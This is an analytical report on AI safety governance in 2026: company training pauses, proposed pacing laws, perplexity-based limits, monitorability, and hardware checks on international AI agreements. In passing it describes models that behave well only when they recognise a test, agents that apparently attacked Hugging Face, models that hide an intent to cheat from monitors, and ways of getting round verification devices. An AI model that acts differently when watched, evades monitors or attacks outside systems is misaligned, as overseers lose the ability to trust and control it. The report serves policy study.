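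If a model recognises a test, the results can be misleading even when the tasks are realistic. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of trials, a tenth of the true rate. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set a rate of recognition that blocks further training. That is sensible, but it depends on detecting when a model has recognised a test without mentioning it.

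Tests can also leave out conditions that affect how a model behaves. A test of one agent working alone could not have shown what 1,200 agents would do together at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff may give an internal model access to the wider internet, their messages and the company's code, none of which it has in a sandbox.

Releasing a model in stages helps a company find faults that arise in rare tasks or untried conditions. If 1,000 employees each give the model 20 tasks a day and a fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks, the company should see about two cases a day before the public can use the model. This works if monitors recognise the fault and the harm is small enough to put right. Staged release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the July agents had not reached even the first stage of use.

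### The pauses of 2026

Companies had said for years that they would slow down if safety required it, and in 2026 some did. Axios reported that in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its models for release. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

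Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). In November he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

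Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay to pre-training. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. That number does not show how serious the problems were, but it suggests that there was plenty of known work to do.

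A six-week delay is short compared with safety lag. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks, which is only about a thirteenth of the time needed for a safeguard that takes 18 months to build. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay may use up much of a company's lead and still be too short for difficult safety research.

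Outsiders cannot easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, which it filed on 26 October. The blogger concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, and therefore believes Anthropic did postpone something. But the filing came before the announcement, which makes it less likely that the delay was a new response to the essay's argument.

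### Anthropic's five principles for a law

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. He proposed embedded evaluators, joint action by democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and cooperation with China on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into five principles for legislation. He still rejects a full pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. The law would apply only to frontier companies:

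| Principle | What the law would require | What somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | Whether the report is honest and complete |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model | Dangerous abilities, including any the model does not display |
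| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Whether the company withholds anything important |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps improve later ones | What researchers use each model for |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond set thresholds without matching gains in safety | Both capability and safety |

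The last principle is the most demanding. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, which is reasonable because better algorithms let companies build a more capable model with the same chips. But a regulator can count chips before training begins, while it can't measure a model's capabilities until the model is at least partly trained. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a matching gain in safety, which nobody has a general way to measure. A workable law would probably have to name particular safeguards for each threshold. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency.

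Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety document for California's law and a separate policy of its own. He values the existing reports because they often contain facts that embarrass the companies publishing them. A legal duty to report might make companies more guarded, but it would also bind those that now publish little.

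Embedded evaluators are meant to make such evasion harder, because someone working inside a company can ask follow-up questions and notice what a report omits. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic committed in September to giving outsiders permanent access. OpenAI followed. METR's review of Anthropic's research was an early result. Mowshowitz complains that in practice neither company gives evaluators everything an employee would see, because both want to protect trade secrets.

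The proposed law is modelled on bank supervision. Bank examiners also handle secrets, but they work for a public authority and a bank cannot make them leave. An AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can decide what they see and how much they publish. Evaluators could still settle some of the doubts about the delay by confirming the date pre-training began.

### How much a waiting period slows things down

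The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its own successor without human involvement. Amodei says AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own new frontier models, far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Both waits exempt safety work.

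A waiting period delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers can carry on with the old model. Suppose research goes *k* times as fast with the new model. In a wait of *w* days, researchers with the old model do work that would have taken *w*/*k* days with the new one. The delay is therefore

*w*(1 − 1/*k*),

as long as the research takes longer than the wait.

| Waiting period | Delay if the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast | Delay if it makes research twice as fast | Most rounds of self-improvement in a year |
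|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.8 days | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | 4 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would hardly slow research if each new model brought only a modest speedup. The rule has more effect as the speedup grows, which is when people would most want to slow research down. The last column shows the longest possible chain of models, each helping to build the next, if building took no time. Any fixed wait therefore rules out endless rounds of improvement within a few months, but 26 rounds in a year could still make AI far more capable.

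A company could weaken the rule by making many small improvements, none of which produces a "much more capable" model. Tech Trenches objects to the exemption for safety work because Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies. Even in good faith, it is hard to separate safety work from work that makes models more capable, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for building the next one. Evaluators with access to records of how researchers used a new model could at least challenge doubtful cases.

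### OpenAI's limits relative to people

A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They call for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if they could not understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

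OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options.

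Perplexity is a useful measure because developers can calculate it for any text, it changes smoothly as models improve, and it doesn't run out of hard questions as a fixed exam does. But it depends on how a company's software divides the text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of 1/64. If one divides the passage into three pieces and the other into six, their perplexities are 4 and 2, so the second model appears twice as good. Regulators could avoid this by measuring prediction per letter, on text that no model had seen in training.

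Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The second problem matters more for a limit, because a company could comply with a perplexity limit and still produce a far more capable agent by giving its model better tools and more time to think. Perplexity also doesn't relate a model's abilities to a person's, so someone would still have to decide which score was too far above human ability.

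For the first threshold, OpenAI wants to require monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Testers can estimate monitorability by measuring the share of known violations a monitor catches, though they may not know about the violations that matter most. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The essay gives no figures, but this directly supports the claim that capability is advancing faster than safety, and it comes from a company with a commercial reason not to say so.

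NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The missing details include where the first limit would be, who would check that companies kept to it and what would happen if one did not. OpenAI has promised to publish its own perplexity scores over time, but outsiders cannot reproduce them because they come from its internal code.

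### Self-interest and enforcement

Both proposals come from companies that would be subject to them and might profit from them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed a slowdown. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead and spends less to do so.

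Events in late 2026 give this suspicion some support. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two further models in November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches admits, so the rise is little evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The proposed law would also spare smaller companies, which one would not expect from a leader trying to burden newcomers. A rule can be good even if it serves a company's interests, so the motive is mainly a reason to have someone else do the checking.

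Amodei accepts this, and says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. OpenAI's plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives governments no specific role. OpenAI itself complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals work to comparable standards, which is the weakness of that arrangement.

The less likely a violation is to be detected, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. Suppose a company could gain $2 billion by ignoring a waiting period, and outsiders have a 25% chance of finding out. A fine would have to exceed $8 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If embedded evaluators raise the chance of detection to 90%, a fine of just over $2.2 billion is enough. The power to block the model may deter companies better than a fine, because it takes away what they hoped to gain.

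The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would provide a narrow version of that power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the American think tank FAI. This emergency power suits a danger that officials have already recognised, but it would not by itself require a company to show that its safeguards were adequate before training went ahead. The bill would also override new state laws on matters such as outside audits and incident reports, whereas Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules.

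Private auditors could do much of the routine work, as they do for company accounts. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the government must approve these auditors and keep the power to act when they fail. Auditors whose income depends on AI companies have a reason to be lenient, and the government may be the only customer that wants them to report problems.

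Other critics think all these conditions are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Under a ban, regulators would not have to judge whether safeguards had kept up with capability. They would still need a threshold and a test to decide which models were illegal, and they would have to apply the test before a company finished training such a model. An American ban or limit on the speed of AI development also would not bind developers in China, whose models Amodei estimates are no more than six to 12 months behind in most cases.

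## Checking that rival companies and states keep an agreement

American limits on AI would be easier to defend if China accepted similar ones and each government could check that the other kept to them. Rival companies also need to check on each other, but they can sign contracts, admit embedded evaluators and answer to a regulator who can demand their records. Governments need evidence that doesn't depend on the other side's honesty, because no court can force a nuclear-armed state to hand over records.

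### How detection changes the best choice

Suppose states A and B can each either restrain their AI development or race. The table shows how much one year of each outcome is worth to A, using invented values. B's position is the same.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6 | 0 |
| A races | 10 | 2 |

A and B both prefer mutual restraint, worth 6 to each, to a mutual race, worth 2. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If neither can see what the other is doing, both race.

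Now suppose they agree to hold back for five years. If both comply, each gets 30. If A races secretly and B never finds out, A gets 50. If B finds out after *t* years, B starts racing too, and A gets 10*t* + 2(5 − *t*).

| When B finds out | Value of cheating to A if caught | Chance of being caught that makes cheating unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 14 | Above 56% |
| After 1 year | 18 | Above 63% |
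| After 2 years | 26 | Above 83% |
| After 3 years | 34 | None is high enough |

In this example, a system that catches 60% of violations within six months deters cheating, but one that catches every violation after three years does not. Faster progress leaves less time to detect cheating, because halving the doubling time lets a cheat gain in six months what used to take a year. If A's secret lead grew large enough to disarm B, B's threat to start racing would no longer deter A.

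Detection also helps states that don't want to cheat. Suppose A's leaders fear losing control of their own AI, so racing alone is worth only 5 to them. They would then keep the agreement if they were sure B would too. But restraint is worth nothing to them if B races, so they should restrain only if they think B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. An honest state therefore has its own reason to let rivals check that it is complying.

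False alarms can undermine an agreement too. If one of 500 large data centres breaks the rules, a check that catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites will raise about ten false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 will be real. A government that retaliated after every alarm would mostly be punishing rivals for innocent sites. If a second, independent check of the same quality also flags a site, the chance that it is the violator rises to about 80%, but requiring both checks to flag a site means missing 19% of violations.

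### What outsiders can check

| What they check | Evidence it gives | False alarms | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip numbers and locations | How much computing power a state has, and where | Broken, resold or badly recorded chips | Smuggled, rented or secretly made chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Power use | The size of a site and how busy it is | Ordinary cloud services and other heavy users | Private generators, and work split among small sites |
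| Data centre inspections | The type of chips and how they are connected | Repairs that make the records wrong | Undeclared sites, and software changed after the visit |
| Proofs of training | Which calculations produced a model | Rounding differences between chips | Models trained on undeclared chips |

**Chips.** In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees that ARIA commissioned, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Counting would start at the factories, because chips are much harder to find once sold. A chip could later help prove its location. A trusted computer sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip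 that is where it should be appear too far away. The check also fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere.

Customers in one country can use chips located in another. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centres it rents abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. On that forecast, inspectors who counted only the chips legally present in China would miss nearly 40% of the total. The forecast may prove wrong because the United States restricted both routes in November, but inspectors would still need a way to measure any smuggling that continues.

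**Power.** If an AI chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, which is more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Power lines, substations and waste heat on that scale are hard to hide. The pattern of power use can also help show what the chips are doing, because demand from a chat service rises and falls with its users' day, while a training run keeps its chips busy day and night. But a developer could run training alongside a public service, or add pointless work to disguise the pattern, so power readings are better for choosing which sites to visit than for proving a violation.

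Inspectors can compare the chips' serial numbers with the registry and check whether the cabling could support training a large model, which needs very fast connections between thousands of chips. But they cannot tell from the hardware what software will run on it next week. If they also examine the software, they may learn how to copy it, so a government might refuse to let them in.

A developer could use a "proof of training" to show how it trained a model without handing the model over. It saves a copy at regular points during training and publishes a fingerprint of each, a short number calculated from the file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the model from it. An inspector then picks some stretches of training at random, and the developer reruns them in its own building on a computer that both sides trust. The computer checks that each rerun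 starts from the recorded copy and ends close to the next one, and reports only whether it passed.

Suppose the developer has falsified 50 of the 1,000 stretches of a training run, perhaps to hide forbidden training data. Rerunning 60 stretches at random finds at least one falsified stretch about 95% of the time and uses 6% of the computing of the original training. If only one stretch is falsified, the same check finds it 6% of the time. Chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the check has to allow small mismatches, and a careful cheat could try to stay within that tolerance.

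A developer with a valid proof about one model still has to account for whatever else its chips did. If a site had a million chip-days available and the declared training used 700,000, the other 300,000 still need explaining. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct while revealing nothing else about it, which would remove the need for a trusted computer. Producing one for the training of a frontier model would take far too much computing to be practical today.

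### How a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee works

All four checks show what a state has or has done. A hardware-enabled guarantee could also restrict what it does next, because the chip would not run a forbidden task. This could help with the commitment problem, since other states do not need to trust a state to keep a promise it cannot easily break.

In the design that Aarne and Petrie examine, each AI chip comes with a small guarantee processor that can make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. If two states agreed to limit the size of training runs, the processors on all the chips used in a run would add up its calculations and stop it if it exceeded the limit. If the run stayed within the limit, they would sign a report that it complied, which a rival could check without seeing the model.

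An operator might try to open the device and disconnect the processor, so a secure enclosure surrounds both the processor and the AI chip. If the enclosure detects tampering, the device disables itself. Anyone who wants to break the rules then has to defeat the enclosure on every chip they need.

The limit will go out of date as AI improves, so the processor must accept new rules, but only if the right parties have digitally signed them. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring every approver to agree, with a large majority as an alternative. Requiring everyone to agree makes a harmful rule harder to pass but a good one easier to block. Suppose there are five approvers, each with an independent 5% chance of being controlled by someone who wants a harmful rule and an independent 10% chance of blocking a good one. If all five must sign, a harmful rule has about a 1 in 3 million chance of passing,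 and a good one has a 41% chance of being blocked. If four signatures are enough, those chances become about 1 in 33,000 and 8%.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a harmful rule could pass | Chance that a good rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 in 3.2 million | 59% |
| Four of five | About 1 in 33,000 | 92% |

Requiring every approver to agree protects better against abuse, but it can leave old rules in force after AI has changed. Aarne and Petrie would make each update expire, so that everyone has to keep up to date, and would keep a baseline set of rules to fall back on. A state that dislikes the current rules has a reason to block their renewal if the baseline is generous, but a strict baseline lets a single approver hold back everybody's chips.

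### Why a rival would trust the device

China and the United States have little reason to trust processors designed by each other's companies. Existing commercial designs are the quickest starting point, but Aarne and Petrie warn that chip companies skimp on security testing to release products sooner, and that they plan for attackers far weaker than a government. Even an open design could contain a subtle, deliberate weakness. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting such weaknesses in two American encryption standards.

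Rivals could instead design the device together and make each other justify every choice. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless both gave the same output. A secret flaw in one processor would then not be enough to permit a forbidden task. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost might be tolerable, for example if security rose from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip. However, a processor designed to give the wrong output could lock a rival's devices, so this arrangement protects against cheating better than against sabotage.

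The enclosure is the hardest part to trust. Reviewers can prove much about software, as seL4's engineers did, and about a processor's logical design, but the science of physical defences is less established. One bloc could build the enclosures that protect the other bloc's chips, since it would have a strong reason to make them secure.

A trusted design also has to survive manufacture. Aarne and Petrie want inspectors from each major bloc in the factories, machines that produce only the approved design, and random testing of finished devices. If testers take one device in 1,000 and *n* are compromised, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is

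1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Above 99.99% |

Sampling therefore gives good protection against secretly training a large model, which needs many compromised chips, but almost no protection against theft. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to get a powerful model out of the protected system. The table also assumes that testers recognise every compromised device they test. If they recognise only half, the 63% falls to 39%.

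### What exists in 2026

Several of the parts already exist separately. Companies sell security processors and tamper-resistant casings, mostly for commercial purposes, and open projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4 offer components that outsiders can inspect. Adding location checks to chips is also fairly manageable. Hendrycks and colleagues class it as a well-defined technical task, unlike the open-ended work of enforcing export controls and confirming that owners have retired their old chips.

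No one has yet built a complete device that rival states trust, or set up the international body that would approve one. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version of the system could expand fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer. Software changes can reach some existing chips within months, but a new processor and enclosure have to go into new chips, which commonly take two or three years to get from design to production. States would have to negotiate a joint design before that. At the rates used earlier, capability would grow 23-fold in three years if it doubled every eight months, and 512-fold if it doubled every four. Governments that want this option therefore have to pay for the engineering before they agree on how to use it.

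### Old chips, smaller training runs and keys

New devices don't cover chips already sold. If the world's computing power grew by a factor of 3.75 each year, as the rates from Google DeepMind's researchers imply, and every new AI chip carried the mechanism, older chips would make up 27% of the total after one year and 7% after two. Aarne and Petrie propose registering these older chips, but think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. They accept that some people would still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, but doubt that this would stop the system from governing the most powerful models.

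That reply gets weaker as algorithms improve. If developers need a third as many chips each year to reach the same capability, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 11,000 in two years and 400 in five. If a cheat needed only 400 compromised devices, the random sample would have a one-in-three chance of including any of them. An agreement can control the strongest models for much longer than it can prevent access to any fixed level of capability. Aarne and Petrie want negotiators to revise the thresholds over time, but lower thresholds cover far more people and far more innocent work.

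Whoever controls the keys also gains power over everyone else's computers. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, one bloc could restrict the other's chips by exploiting a flaw in the licences that devices need to keep operating. American export controls have already cut European banks off from AI models they were using, so the worry is plausible. Joint consent stops one government from abusing the system alone, but it doesn't protect citizens from a rule that all the governments like, such as a ban on tools that help people evade censorship.

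Even governments that intend to comply have reasons for secrecy. A rival could use a registry of data centres to choose missile targets, and a state may not want to reveal how much of its computing serves its armed forces. A signed report that reveals only whether a site followed the rules could help. But rivals would still want to check that the state had declared every site, and they would probably rely on their intelligence agencies for that, as states do with nuclear weapons.

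Aarne and Petrie concede that an agreement could solve the other risks and still leave states afraid of a sudden shift in power. Even if both sides trained only safe models and never let criminals use them, one side could build data centres faster, discover better weapons with AI that the agreement permits, and leave the other defenceless. Preventing this would take rules about the balance of power, such as a cap on each side's computing power relative to the other's. Such rules interfere much more with a state's sovereignty than safety standards do, and the side that is ahead has the least reason to accept them.

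Hardware cannot remove this fear completely, because a state can leave the agreement and build chips without the mechanism. But the hardware can still give others time to respond. If a state needed two years to replace its restricted chips, and others noticed when it started, they would have most of those two years. In the table at the start of this section, this extra time is the difference between catching a cheat almost immediately and catching one too late.

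### Where diplomacy stands

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 called for technical tools to support this kind of restraint. Governments have so far started with something simpler. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a mutual warning system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that he kept chip export controls out of it. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two countries agreed to the warning channel and to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their statements differed mainly in vocabulary. The US called the subject "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take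 place by November, while China called it AI and said the exchange would take place in November.

For the channel to work, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree how serious an incident has to be before one tells the other. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If they had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, the US government could not have warned anyone during those nine days, because it would not have known about the attack. The channel can stop an accident from being mistaken for a deliberate attack, but because it relies on honest reports, it cannot show whether a state is keeping a promise.

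On 10 November Bessent described a somewhat broader aim, which was for the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected this to happen. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. If the restriction worked, it would make a count of China's computing power more accurate. But it also gives China another reason to build its own chips, which no foreign registry could count without access to Chinese factories.

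Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would address Brundage's worry about a flash war, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very difficult because an outside observer could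 not tell whether an officer was thinking about the computer's suggestions or approving them automatically.

The two governments then set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December it was still unclear whether the meeting had taken place or what it had produced. Three days before the planned date, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步該谈什么* (2026), Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such requirements would be easier to check than a limit on secret training, since others can test a released model.

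A joint slowdown looks much less likely. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI, and Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Chinese advisers have rejected calls by Amodei and Altman to slow down. One of them, Gao Wen, wants restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Another, Gong Ke, suggests treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports.

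Triolo says the warning channel needs compulsory reports, so the two governments could make progress on them without agreeing about speed. They would still have to settle who oversees the result. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which had co-leaders from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, proposes a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls. Neither position suits Washington. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
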